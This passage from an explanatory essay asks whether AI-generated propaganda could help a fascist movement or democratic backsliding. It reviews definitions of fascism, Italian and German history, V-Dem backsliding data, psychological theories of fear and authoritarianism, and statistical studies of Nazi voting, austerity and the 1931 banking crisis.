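# Fear, fascism and AI-generated propaganda: could a 1930s-style movement rise again?

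## What fascism and democratic backsliding are

Fascism was a form of mass politics that began in Italy in 1919 and by 1933 had ended democratic government there and in Germany. Fascist movements promised national rebirth, used organised violence against opponents and rejected liberal democracy, the system in which courts, a free press and individual rights limit what an elected government may do. Propaganda and fear figure in most accounts of how these movements succeeded. AI systems can now cheaply produce text, images, audio, video and conversation to advance a political cause, under a false name if the user wishes. This has revived an old worry about whether a movement like those of the interwar years could rise again with such help. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as such a movement, and on whether a movement is the right thing to look for.

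### Two ways of defining fascism

The word "fascism" does little to explain what fascism is. Benito Mussolini seems to have coined *fascismo* in 1919 from *fascio*, which Italian syndicalists (radical trade unionists) had used since the 1890s to mean a brotherhood in action. "Fascist" has since become an all-purpose insult.

In *The Nature of Fascism*, the British historian Roger Griffin defines fascism as an ideology with "a palingenetic form of populist ultranationalism" at its core. Palingenetic means concerned with rebirth. Fascists, in this account, believe that the nation is dying and that the people, once roused, can revive it by sweeping away the order that is killing it. Because the definition rests on beliefs, it can include a dozen men with a newsletter. It excludes a general who seizes power to keep things as they are; a communist party, whose doctrine claims to hold for all nations;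 and a nationalist party that wants fewer immigrants but is content with the constitution.

The American historian Robert Paxton (1998) points out in *The Five Stages of Fascism* that fascist programmes are poor guides to what fascists did. Mussolini's 1919 programme called for votes for women, an eight-hour day and the confiscation of church lands, but he dropped such demands once he needed conservative allies. A few months before he became prime minister, he replied to the newspaper *Il Mondo* that his programme was "to break the bones of the democrats of Il Mondo" (quoted in Garrick-Mason's review of Paxton's later book on fascism).

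Paxton's alternative is to follow fascism through time, in five stages:

1. Creation. Thinkers and small groups attack liberal values in the name of something that is neither conservative nor socialist. Every modern state has had such people since the First World War.
2. Taking root. The movement becomes a party that speaks for real interests and can act decisively in national politics. This happens rarely.
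3. Gaining power. So far fascists have done this only in cooperation with conservative elites, never by a coup of their own.
4. Exercising power. The leader, his party's militants, the regular state officials and the old elites (army, churches, business) struggle for dominance.
5. Radicalisation or decay. Mussolini's regime settled into routine dictatorship after 1926, except during its colonial wars. Nazi Germany alone radicalised fully, in a war of extermination.

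The fourth stage rules out most of the cases that Paxton does not count as fascist. Ordinary authoritarian rulers have no single party or give it little power, and they prefer a passive population, whereas fascists try to create enthusiasm. Stalin had a party and plenty of enthusiasm, but the revolution had left no independent elites for him to bargain with. Paxton also excludes people who only look like fascists. He argues that skinheads would become the equivalent of Mussolini's squads only if important conservatives began to cultivate them as a weapon against an internal enemy.

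Paxton's approach admits at least one surprising case, the first Ku Klux Klan, which former Confederate officers set up after the American Civil War. The Klan had a uniform, used intimidation and claimed to be a rival authority to the state, and Paxton thinks fascism arguably began there. The Klan is a doubtful case under Griffin's test, because its founders wanted to restore an overturned order more than they wanted a nation reborn. Anyone can apply Griffin's test to a manifesto on the day it appears, while Paxton's requires watching a movement's conduct and its allies, which takes longer but gives a better answer.

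A working definition can combine both by describing fascism as a mass movement of extreme nationalism that promises national rebirth, uses organised violence and rejects liberal democracy. The word "mass" excludes a newsletter that promotes these ideas without a large following.

### Italy 1919–1926 and Germany 1928–1933

Mussolini founded the Fasci di combattimento, or combat leagues, in Milan in March 1919, and voters rejected them outright that November. His lieutenants in the provinces then attacked Slovenes in Trieste in July 1920 and, that autumn and winter, the socialists who were organising farm workers in the Po Valley. In May 1921 the Fascists won 35 seats in parliament on a joint list with the governing liberals, and in November they became a party. The king made Mussolini prime minister at the end of October 1922, during the March on Rome. The Acerbo law of 1923 promised two thirds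 of the seats to the leading list if it won at least a quarter of the vote, and Mussolini's list easily won the violent election of April 1924. In June Fascists murdered the socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti. Mussolini took responsibility for the violence in a January 1925 speech that began the dictatorship, and by the end of 1926 his government had banned the opposition parties.

In Germany the Nazi party of Adolf Hitler was marginal as late as 1928. Its results in the five Reichstag elections from 1928 to March 1933 were these:

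| Reichstag election | Nazi share of the vote | Nazi seats |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 of 491 |
| 14 September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 of 577 |
| 31 July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 of 608 |
| 6 November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 of 584 |
| 5 March 1933 | 43.9% | 288 of 647 |

The Nazis never won a majority, and their share of the vote fell by about four percentage points in the last election before Hitler took office. Parliament was already weak by then, since from 1930 chancellors had governed largely through the emergency decrees of President Paul von Hindenburg. Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. After a fire gutted the Reichstag building on 27 February, the president signed a decree suspending civil liberties. The election of 5 March took place with that decree in force and many communists under arrest, so the Nazi result does not show how much support the party would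 have had in a free election. On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. A law of 14 July, less than six months after Hitler's appointment, made the Nazi party the only legal one.

### Backsliding and breakdown

Few democracies have ended that way lately. The usual account of what happens instead comes from the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, whose *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) defines backsliding as the state-led weakening or elimination of any of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. This definition is broad enough to include military coups, so she divides backsliding into types. In everyday use, the word means the type she calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on his own power one by one, through votes and laws.

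In a coup, officers or other state elites remove the leader. In an executive coup, such as Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992, an elected president suspends the constitution all at once. In executive aggrandizement, the leader stays in office and the change is gradual. Bermeo's main example is Turkey, where a vote or an elected official was behind each step. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election, and in 2004 his government changed the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the state deemed controversial. A 2010 referendum let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister direct power over appointments to the body that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

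Elections continue throughout, but the government tilts them well before polling day by keeping rivals off the ballot, starving them of airtime, packing the electoral commission or rewriting the rules. Such a government can still lose, and Javier Corrales, a political scientist at Amherst College, argues in European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Corrales* that even heavily manipulated elections can remain competitive. Poland is now recovering from its democratic decline over the past decade. Bermeo cited the Venezuelan opposition's landslide in the 2015 legislative election as a hopeful case, but Venezuela now ranks among the least democratic countries in the world.

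Breakdown is the end of democratic government, whether by coup, emergency powers or legal takeover, and backsliding does not always lead to it. In Germany in 1933, emergency powers and a legal takeover ended democracy very quickly. Italy is harder to classify, because its breakdown took four years and included a rewritten electoral law and an election that the opposition was allowed to contest but lost. Without the squads and the murder of Matteotti, parts of it would fit Bermeo's account of aggrandizement quite well.

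### How many democracies are in decline

The standard figures on democratic backsliding come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 44 countries moving away from democracy in 2025 and 18 moving towards it. The highest number moving away was 50, in 2021. V-Dem counts a country as moving away when its score on an electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.01 a year and by more than 0.1 in total within several years.

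Of the 44 countries, 16 were already autocracies and became harsher. The other 28 began as democracies, and 15 of them no longer are, including recent cases such as Georgia and Mexico. Nord and colleagues conclude from this that a democracy that starts to slide is more likely to break down than to survive. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it covers only declines still under way in 2025. It leaves out countries that have already reversed their decline, such as South Korea and Mauritius, and those whose decline is complete, such as Türkiye. Eight of the 13 countries that are still democracies joined the list only this year or last, and nobody knows how they will end up. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) found the opposite for 1920 to 2019, when backsliding democracies survived more often than they broke down.

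A more basic objection is that experts have to judge whether an election was "free and fair", and those who read every week that democracy is dying may judge more harshly than they used to. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, therefore used measures that require little judgment. If leaders were entrenching themselves around the world, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections, but they were losing at about the same rate as in the late 1990s. Winners' vote shares had, if anything, shrunk. Of 234 leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018, 60 made a serious attempt to evade it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over the period. The one clearly bad sign was the number of journalists in jail, which had climbed since about 2000, although killings of journalists had fallen since about 2008.

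Little and Meng do not deny that Hungary and Venezuela became less democratic, and they acknowledge that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that such measures miss. Most of their election data end in 2020, so they don't cover events in the United States since 2025.

V-Dem researchers have tried to test the bias directly. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A randomly chosen half answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), this group rated its own countries at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. As a check, the experts also rated local restaurants, and the global question lowered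 those scores from 0.71 to 0.63.

Marquardt and colleagues take this as evidence that experts can keep their mood from affecting how they judge their subject. They may be right, but the margin of error on the democracy result runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the effect could be as large as the one on restaurants. A single survey question is also a weak substitute for ten years of headlines, and the study comes from V-Dem itself.

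The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng's reply to their critics, notes that nobody disputed their finding on electoral competition and that everyone agrees some countries are backsliding. The two sides still dispute whether a world average has fallen modestly. The evidence for particular countries, such as the evidence about Turkey's judges, does not depend on that average.

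### Why "1930s-style" is a demanding standard

Nord and colleagues title one page of their report "Worse Than the 1930s." The claim comes from an article by Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, who found that the present wave of democratic decline is longer, wider and greater in magnitude than the interwar one. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, Lindberg also observes that today's wave moves much more slowly and typically stops short of the consolidation and violence of the twentieth century. He measures democratic decline whatever its cause, so more countries could be losing democracy than in 1933 even if none of them had a fascist party.

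A movement on the 1930s model had its own army and a mass membership, and once in power it ended competitive elections. The SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, had more than 400,000 men by the summer of 1932, about four times the number of soldiers that the Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany. The party itself had some 850,000 members when Hitler took office. Many parties today have one of these features, but it is hard to name one in a functioning democracy that has all three.

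Scholars disagree about what counts as fascism, most loudly in the case of the United States. Paxton had long resisted calling Donald Trump a fascist. In January 2021, after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his defeat, he wrote in *Newsweek* that he no longer objected to the label. Richard Evans, a British historian of Nazi Germany, disagreed in the *New Statesman* that same month. He argued that fascism came out of the First World War and set about militarising a whole society for conquest, which Trump was not doing. Paxton was looking at what a crowd did on a leader's behalf, and Evans at the aims of the 1930s regimes, so more facts about Trump might not have resolved their disagreement.

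The measured decline of democracy in the United States is a separate matter from the label "fascism". Nord and colleagues no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. It lost a third of its score in 2025 alone on their index of how far the legislature constrains the president. Its election scores held steady, but the V-Dem Institute updates them only in election years and named the 2026 midterms as the test.

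The worry about AI-generated propaganda raises two questions that require different evidence. The first is whether it can help a fascist movement grow by getting large numbers of people to join, march, vote and perhaps fight for a cause that most of them did not support before. The second is whether it can help an elected government erode democracy from within. Such a government already has its voters, but it needs to keep them while it takes over the courts and broadcasters, and it needs its opponents to remain divided.

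## Theories that give fear a central role

Explanations of why people join a fascist movement, or tolerate a government that is dismantling democracy, usually include fear. The common phrase "fear is the key ingredient" combines four claims. Ordinary people may join because they fear poverty, disorder, war or an outside group. Property owners, officials and conservative politicians may help because they fear losing their position, above all to the left. Voters may let their own side break democratic rules because they believe the other side will destroy democracy if it gets the chance. Opponents may keep quiet because someone has threatened them.

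Any one of these could be true while the others are false, and different evidence would count against each:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Mass fear recruits supporters | Frightened people are no likelier to join or vote for the movement than calm people in similar circumstances, or they turn to moderate parties |
| Elite fear brings powerful allies | Conservatives help fascists as readily where the left is weak as where it is strong |
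| Fear of opponents excuses breaches of democratic rules | Voters who expect the worst of the other side punish their own leader's breaches as much as other voters do |
| Intimidation silences resistance | Opposition parties keep their voters, members and meetings in the places where violence is worst |

Each of these tests needs a comparison. Most Germans had something to fear in 1932, so finding that Nazi voters were afraid proves little without also counting the frightened people who voted for someone else.

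### Fromm and the escape from isolation

Erich Fromm, a German psychoanalyst who had emigrated to the United States, made the classic argument for the claim about mass fear in *Escape from Freedom* (1941). The book appeared in Britain as *The Fear of Freedom* (1942).

Fromm argues that older societies restricted people but gave them a secure place. When that order broke down, people gained independence but lost this security, which left them isolated, anxious and powerless. Fromm thinks nobody can bear this indefinitely. A person can reconnect with the world through love and work, which he calls positive freedom, or give up freedom to escape the isolation. In democracies, people mostly give up freedom by conforming, until they want whatever they think others expect them to want. In fascist countries, they gave it up by submitting to a leader.

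In Fromm's account, submission appeals to isolated people because they hope to gain strength by merging with something more powerful. They often want to dominate others as well, since ruling someone is another way of not being alone. Nazism gave them a leader to obey and minorities to despise.

In Fromm's account, isolation afflicts modern people everywhere, so it cannot by itself explain why so many Germans gave in to it when they did. He points to the lower middle class of shopkeepers, artisans and white-collar workers. Before 1914 they had relied on the monarchy, the family and the habit of saving. The monarchy fell in 1918, inflation wiped out their savings by 1923, and the depression after 1929 undid the recovery that had followed. Workers had meanwhile risen in status, so the shopkeeper no longer had anyone to look down on. Fromm argues that these people saw their troubles as the humiliation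 of Germany rather than the decline of their class, and the Nazis promised to reverse that humiliation. Hitler also understood the attraction of company. Fromm quotes a passage from *Mein Kampf* about a man who feels small in his workshop and then finds himself at a mass meeting among thousands who share his convictions.

Fromm did not think this explained everyone. Most workers, liberals and Catholics never admired the Nazis, and he attributed their weak resistance to exhaustion and resignation. After 1933 many became loyal because opposing the government now meant cutting themselves off from other Germans. He also thought mass fear could not have brought Hitler to power without the support of big industry and large landowners, who acted mainly out of economic interest.

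Fromm's evidence is thin. He says that the average person is unaware of the isolation, because it is too frightening to face and daily routine covers it up. A shopkeeper who voted Nazi and felt calm would therefore not count against the theory, and it is hard to say what evidence would. Fromm did have about 600 questionnaires that he and his colleagues had collected from German workers and employees in 1929–30. A minority of the respondents had what he called an authoritarian character, about as many had a strong desire for freedom, and most were a mixture. A survey of workers and employees is also an odd basis for a theory that depends heavily on shopkeepers and artisans.

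### Stenner's authoritarian dynamic

The political psychologist Karen Stenner's theory is much easier to test. In *Kindred Spirits, Common Spark*, the theory chapter of her 2005 book *The Authoritarian Dynamic*, she separates a person's lasting predisposition from the conditions that activate it and from the intolerance that results.

The predisposition is a preference for what Stenner calls "oneness and sameness" over freedom and difference. To measure it, she asks people which of two qualities matters more in a child, such as independence or respect for elders, and curiosity or good manners. These questions don't mention politics, so the measure doesn't contain the attitudes she wants to explain. In *Authoritarianism* (2020), an essay for the British anti-extremism group HOPE not hate, she writes that about a third of people in liberal democracies have this predisposition. Twin studies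 suggest it is about 50% heritable.

Stenner calls the condition that activates the authoritarian predisposition "normative threat". Stenner and Haidt (2018) argue in *Authoritarianism Is Not a Momentary Madness* that common authority and shared values hold large, diverse societies together, so people with the predisposition feel threatened when leaders seem unworthy of respect or when nobody seems to agree on what is right. They then want restrictions on immigrants, minorities, dissidents and "deviants" all at once, even if their original worry concerned only one of these groups. In reassuring times, they may be hard to tell apart from other people.

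Stenner and Haidt write the theory as predisposition multiplied by normative threat. A fuller version, of the kind a researcher would fit to survey data, is:

intolerance = a + b(predisposition) + c(threat) + d(predisposition × threat)

Suppose that predisposition and threat each run from 0 to 1, and intolerance from 0 to 100. Then a is the intolerance of someone with no predisposition in calm times, and b is how much more intolerant a fully predisposed person is in the same calm times. The effect of threat on someone with no predisposition is c, and d is the additional effect of threat on someone who is fully predisposed. With the invented values a = 30, b = 5, c = −10 and d = 40, the formula gives these scores:

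| | No threat | Full threat |
|---|---|---|
| No predisposition | 30 | 20 |
| Full predisposition | 35 | 65 |

The gap between the two kinds of people grows from 5 points to 45, and all of that growth comes from d. If d were zero, threat would move everyone by the same amount and the gap would stay at 5. Bad times might still make everyone more intolerant, but threat would not activate the predisposition. Here c is negative because Stenner expects people without the predisposition to become more tolerant under threat.

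Most of this does not show up in averages. If a third of the population were fully predisposed and the rest not at all, average intolerance would rise only from about 32 to 35. A pollster who looked only at the average would conclude that little had changed, even though the country had polarized.

Other researchers expect d to be negative. Marc Hetherington and his colleagues argue that authoritarians are always on their guard, so a terrorist attack hardly changes their views but pushes everyone else towards them. Stevens and Banducci (2022), in *What Are You Afraid of?*, suggest that both sides could be right, because the threats differ. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, physical danger had risen, but normative threat may have fallen, since Republicans and Democrats sang together on the steps of the Capitol. After the Manchester and London Bridge attacks of 2017, British politicians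 argued about police cuts and foreign policy, and both kinds of threat may have risen.

In the HOPE not hate essay, Stenner explains that by "threat" she means detecting a risk to something one values, which in some ways is closer to anger than to fear. People often cite her as showing that fear produces intolerance, which is not quite what she says. She has also found that personal troubles, such as money worries, illness or being a victim of crime, make authoritarians less intolerant, apparently by distracting them from the state of the nation. This finding can be reconciled with Fromm's account of shopkeepers who had plenty of personal troubles, because he thought they had come to see those troubles as the nation's, which would turn a personal threat into a collective one. If Stenner is right, a propagandist should do better by telling authoritarians that their leaders are corrupt and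 their country is falling apart than by telling them that they may lose their jobs.

### Affective intelligence theory

Affective intelligence theory, which the political scientist George Marcus and his colleagues have developed since the late 1980s, is the main rival to the claim about mass fear. In *Applying the Theory of Affective Intelligence to Support for Authoritarian Policies*, Marcus, Valentino and colleagues (2019) reject the common view that threats cause fear and that fear makes people want a strong leader, and they expect fear to have roughly the opposite effect.

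They argue that people handle most situations, including most elections, by doing what has worked before, and only occasionally stop to think. The brain chooses between these approaches by making several emotional assessments at once, before the person is conscious of any of them. Anger signals a familiar enemy, so the person uses the response they already have, with more force and less regard for the consequences. Fear signals something unfamiliar, for which the usual response may be wrong. A frightened person therefore looks for information and considers new options, even new allies.

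Authoritarian leanings and loyalty to the right are political habits in this sense, so anger should strengthen their effect on how people vote, and fear should weaken it. If "threat" in Stenner's formula were replaced with two separate emotions, this theory would predict a positive d for anger and a negative d for fear. The view that fear activates authoritarians would predict a positive d for both.

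Even if d is negative for fear, fear can still increase total support for the far right. Suppose that a far-right party normally has the support of 50% of authoritarian voters and 10% of everyone else, and that fear changes these figures to 40% and 20%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20, which fits the theory that fear loosens habits. But if a third of voters are authoritarian, the party's total support rises from about 23% to about 27%. Marcus and colleagues expect fear generally to reduce support for the far right by weakening the commitment of its usual voters. The total falls only if these losses outweigh any gains among frightened people who used to vote for someone else.

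Marcus and colleagues also think that deliberation can turn out badly. Their example is Pericles, who persuaded the Athenians to abandon their warrior customs and shelter from the Spartans behind walls. The plan worked until plague broke out in the crowded city and killed perhaps a quarter of the population, including Pericles.

Marcus and colleagues imply that the theory conflicts with Stenner's more than it does. They cite her for the view that fear mobilises authoritarians, but if normative threat mostly makes people angry, as her remarks suggest, the two theories predict much the same behaviour. The conflict with Fromm is more serious, because he thought people submit to a leader to escape panic.

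### Fear as an instrument of rule

Fear can also help a movement or government that has won nobody over, as long as it can punish people. The political theorist Judith Shklar built her defence of liberalism on this danger. Kaufmann explains in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar* that she started from the worst evil, which for her was cruelty and the fear it inspires, rather than from an ideal of the good society. She worried most about people with the easiest access to what she called "the instruments of intimidation", and she wanted predictable laws and enforceable rights to restrain them. According to The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job*, she also valued property rights as a way to "divide social power".

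Shklar argued for limits on what governments may do, and did not offer a causal theory of how democracies end. Her argument still shows a gap in the claim about fear of opponents. Someone who dreads what the other party would do with the state has a good reason to want strong courts and limited government, whoever wins, but might instead want his own leader to use the state against that party first. Fear alone does not determine which response he chooses, and the claim requires the second to be common. The second would be more tempting to anyone who doubts that the courts would restrain the other party.

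Corey Robin, a political scientist at Brooklyn College, is more interested in who benefits from fear. In *Fear* (2004), as Kirkus Reviews' *Fear* summarises it, he distinguishes a community's shared fear of some distant danger from people's fear of those above them in wealth, status and power. Leaders can exploit the shared kind by choosing which danger to emphasise, whether a foreign enemy or a rival party. The other kind operates mostly in daily life. In The New Republic's *How Political Fear Works*, Robin writes that this "micro-politics of fear" got almost no attention when his book came out. He suspects this was because mainly Muslims and Arabs were living with it in the years after 2001.

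People deciding whether to sign a petition consider how it could affect their job, mortgage and family. A few dismissals can keep a whole workplace quiet if everyone hears about them. This makes intimidation hard to measure. A town may have no political violence because nobody tried to frighten the opposition, or because the opposition gave up before anyone needed to use violence.

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt argued that fear is useful under an ordinary tyrant, since a frightened person can stay safe by obeying. Totalitarian terror continues after the opposition has gone and strikes people who have done nothing, so fear is no longer a useful guide to how to act. She thought loneliness prepared people for this kind of rule, because people with no party, union or other ties are receptive to an ideology that explains everything from a single premise. Terror then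 isolates them further by making it dangerous to trust anyone.

Arendt also wrote that the true goal of propaganda was "not persuasion but organization". The Nazis repeated the story of a Jewish world conspiracy, but they also made members prove that they had no Jewish ancestors, which made the story part of members' everyday lives. They surrounded members with front organisations of sympathisers, who made the party look respectable and shielded members from people who thought it was mad. If Arendt was right, a study that counts how many minds a leaflet changes will miss much of what propaganda does, because it also keeps believers together and gives them things to do.

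But her account of terror is a poor guide to how fascists come to power. It describes Hitler's and Stalin's regimes at their most extreme, and she thought Mussolini's Italy was not totalitarian for most of its existence. Her points about loneliness and organisation are more relevant to a movement that still has to compete in elections.

### Humiliation, hope and belonging

Fear is about what may happen, but much of what embittered Germans in 1930 had already happened, and humiliation describes their feeling about it better. Fromm mentions young officers who were used to command and could not reconcile themselves to becoming clerks or travelling salesmen. He also notes that workers were much less bitter than the middle class about the Treaty of Versailles, because they saw the lost war as the defeat of a regime they had opposed. Whether the treaty humiliated people depended on what they had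 identified with. Fromm's shopkeeper also seems at least as resentful as he is afraid.

The historian Peter Fritzsche argues in *Germans into Nazis* (1998) that people supported the Nazis largely because they liked what the Nazis stood for, and he rejects the picture of a desperate people altogether. He begins with the patriotic crowds of August 1914, before the defeat, the inflation or the depression. The war gave many Germans an ideal of national unity that cut across class, and during the 1920s they pursued it through veterans' groups, clubs and local politics, with less and less deference to the old elites. The Nazis then offered a *Volksgemeinschaft*, or people's community, which promised workers and the middle class an equal place and excluded Jews.

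Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, found that Nazi party membership grew faster in German towns with more clubs and associations. If loneliness had drawn people to Nazism, membership should have grown fastest where people belonged to few other groups. This finding favours Fritzsche over Arendt and Fromm, at least on how the party recruited.

Griffin put a promise of national rebirth at the centre of fascism, but fear is still part of this account because the promise makes sense only to people who think the nation is in danger of dying. A speaker can present both the danger and the hope in the same speech, and listeners may come for either.

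### Why history rarely separates fear from anger

Anger is even harder than hope to separate from fear. A man who lost his savings in 1923 had good reason to dread poverty and to hate whoever he blamed for the loss. Propagandists encourage both emotions when they describe a danger and name a culprit. Marcus and colleagues cite research showing that terrorist attacks provoke anxiety and anger together. In their theory this is normal, because the brain makes the assessments behind the two emotions in parallel.

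Surviving records offer little evidence of whether fear drove support for the Nazis. Ballot papers show how people voted but not how they felt. Personal testimony is more detailed, but it usually comes later, from people with reasons to present themselves in a certain way. In 1934 the American sociologist Theodore Abel collected hundreds of life stories from Nazi party members by offering prizes for the best ones. Their party had just taken power, so the writers had good reason to recall idealism and leave out any panic.

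A rise in the Nazi vote after an economic shock fits several theories equally well. Fear may have driven people to support a strong leader. Anger may have made nationalists more committed to views they already held. Or fear may have weakened the loyalty of people who had always voted for liberal or conservative parties, and the Nazis may then have won their votes. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have had to ask the same people about both emotions, or provoke one without the other, and nobody did either with a representative sample of German voters in 1932.

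## Economic crisis and votes for interwar extremists

Between 1929 and 1932 the German economy shrank by more than a quarter, and the Nazis grew from a fringe group into the largest party. This suggests that poverty, or the fear of it, made people vote for Hitler. Because the ballot was secret and nobody polled the voters, historians have to use official counts to try to work out who voted for the Nazis, and why. These counts show how many votes each party won in a district and, from the census, roughly how many shopkeepers, Catholics or unemployed people lived there.

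### From districts to voters

This kind of inference can go badly wrong. Imagine two districts with 1,000 voters each:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed voters | 300 | 100 |
| Nazi votes among the unemployed | 0 | 0 |
| Other voters | 700 | 900 |
| Nazi votes among the others | 420 | 270 |
| Nazi share of all votes | 42% | 27% |

One district could have more unemployment and a higher Nazi vote than another even if no unemployed person in either voted Nazi. A factory might have closed there, its former workers stopped buying things, and the shopkeepers who lost their custom changed parties. The surviving records contain only the number of unemployed and the Nazi total for each district. A historian who concluded from these that the unemployed had voted for Hitler would commit the ecological fallacy, the assumption that a pattern among places also holds among the people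 who live in them.

*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) criticises earlier work for inferring how individuals voted from the results for whole areas. The historian Thomas Childers had found high Nazi votes in areas with many blue-collar workers and concluded that these workers supported the party, but their white-collar neighbours could have cast the votes.

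The totals do set some firm limits. If a district has T voters, of whom U are unemployed, and N people voted Nazi, then the number of unemployed Nazi voters, x, must satisfy:

max(0, N − (T − U)) ≤ x ≤ min(N, U)

In district A this puts x between 0 and 300, which is too wide a range to be useful. But if the Nazis had won 900 votes there, at least 200 must have come from the unemployed, because there were only 700 other voters.

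King and colleagues calculated such limits for 681 districts covering almost all of Germany. They then used a statistical model to estimate the likeliest figures within the limits, based on how votes and occupations varied together across districts. Because the model assumes that people in the same occupation behave in broadly similar ways, they ran it separately for six types of area, Protestant or Catholic, with low, medium or high unemployment. This makes the assumption more plausible, but the estimates still depend on it. For each district they had to estimate 30 unknown numbers from 11 known totals (five occupational groups and six ways of voting or abstaining), and they say they cannot give a definitive answer.

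### Shopkeepers and the unemployed

Most groups moved towards the Nazis by about the same amount. Many historians have concluded from this that the Nazis were a "catchall" party of protest, but King and colleagues point out that most groups move together in nearly every election in nearly every country. They therefore looked for groups that departed from the national average. In July 1932, 31.1% of everyone entitled to vote voted for the Nazis.

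The self-employed departed most from this pattern. They included shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers and lawyers, along with a few industrialists whom the census did not list separately. King and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi. Such a high share is hard to believe for any large group, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. In Protestant areas, domestic employees and people who worked in a family business or on a family farm also gave the Nazis above-average support, but blue-collar and white-collar workers did not.

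The unemployed supported the Nazis less than the average voter did. They turned to the Communists and, in Protestant areas, also to the Social Democrats. King and colleagues think they had good reasons, because the Communists offered policies for people without work or property, whereas the Nazis praised private property and enterprise, which appealed more to struggling shopkeepers than to people on the dole. This result counts against any simple prediction that mass job losses, from AI or anything else, would send the jobless to a fascist party.

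Estimates suggest that in Protestant areas, about half of those who had abstained or backed a minor party in 1930 voted for the Nazis in July 1932, but only 1% or 2% of Communist voters did. Since 1924, the self-employed had moved to the Nazis mainly from the liberal parties. Domestic employees had come from the German National People's Party (DNVP), a conservative nationalist party whose support among them fell from about 45% to 5%.

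In Catholic areas, by contrast, domestic employees mostly stayed with the Centre, the Catholic party, which had links to church welfare programmes. Nazi farm policy also suited the mainly Catholic south and west poorly. The Nazis wanted farms to pass undivided to one heir, but families in these regions could live on small plots and had no wish to send their other children to settle in the east.

King and colleagues found one result they could not explain. In Catholic areas with high unemployment, the self-employed voted strongly for the Social Democrats and the Centre. This may count against their theory, or it may be an error in the estimates, since only 32 districts were of this type.

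### Spending cuts and taxes

Government austerity added to the harm done by unemployment. Heinrich Brüning, a Centre politician who was chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, tried to balance the budget by emergency decree. He raised nearly all the main national taxes, cut civil servants' pay and restricted unemployment benefits, and Germans called him the "Hunger Chancellor". He believed visible suffering would win Germany sympathy abroad and help end the reparations it owed for the First World War.

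Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, studied these policies in 98 cities over the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933. They compared each city with itself over time, so that lasting differences such as religion could not produce the result, and adjusted for local unemployment and house-building. When a city's spending was one standard deviation lower (a measure of how widely values spread around their average), its Nazi vote was about 0.42 standard deviations higher (margin of error 0.15 to 0.68). This effect is substantial but leaves much of the Nazi vote unexplained.

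A city in deep trouble might have cut its budget and voted Nazi for the same underlying reason. To deal with this, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used the fact that the national government cut its transfers to all cities, which hurt some much more than others:

percentage cut in city spending = share of the budget that came from transfers × percentage cut in transfers

If transfers fell by 25%, a city that relied on them for 40% of its budget would lose 10% of its spending, while a city that relied on them for 10% would lose 2.5%. The researchers then counted only the cuts predicted by each city's reliance on transfers in 1929, which could not have been a response to the crisis. The estimated effect was 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 without this correction. The margin of error on the corrected figure extends almost to zero, so it supports the main result but adds little certainty.

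The evidence on taxes, from 1,024 districts, is weaker. Between September 1930 and March 1933, the Nazi vote rose more where average income-tax or wage-tax rates had risen more. But the March 1933 election was not free, and when the researchers used the two 1932 elections instead, the income-tax effect halved and the wage-tax effect disappeared.

Of all the spending cuts, those to health and welfare had the largest effect on the Nazi vote. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that in 51 larger cities the vote rose more where death rates rose, and they suggest that austerity increased support for the party partly by causing suffering. They may be right, but they date the rapid rise in deaths to after 1932, by which time the party had already made its largest gains.

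The Centre lost most from the cuts, as one would expect if voters were punishing the chancellor's party. Twelve days after Brüning's fourth decree, Hitler published a pamphlet predicting that the decree "will help my party to victory". Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, began to relax austerity in the second half of 1932, and the Nazi vote fell that November. The economy was also starting to improve, so one election cannot show which change mattered more.

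### The bank failure of 1931

In July 1931 Danatbank, the second-largest bank in Germany, collapsed. A textile company called Nordwolle had hidden huge losses, and its debts to Danatbank equaled 80% of the bank's capital. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, Dresdner Bank failed as well, and the banks closed for three weeks.

*Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) compared 209 cities. It counted a city as exposed if it had a Danatbank branch or if the bank's corporate clients held an above-average share of local company assets. Nearly half were exposed. These cities were larger but otherwise similar to the rest, including in unemployment, religion and income. Before the bank failed, they had also been no more inclined to vote Nazi.

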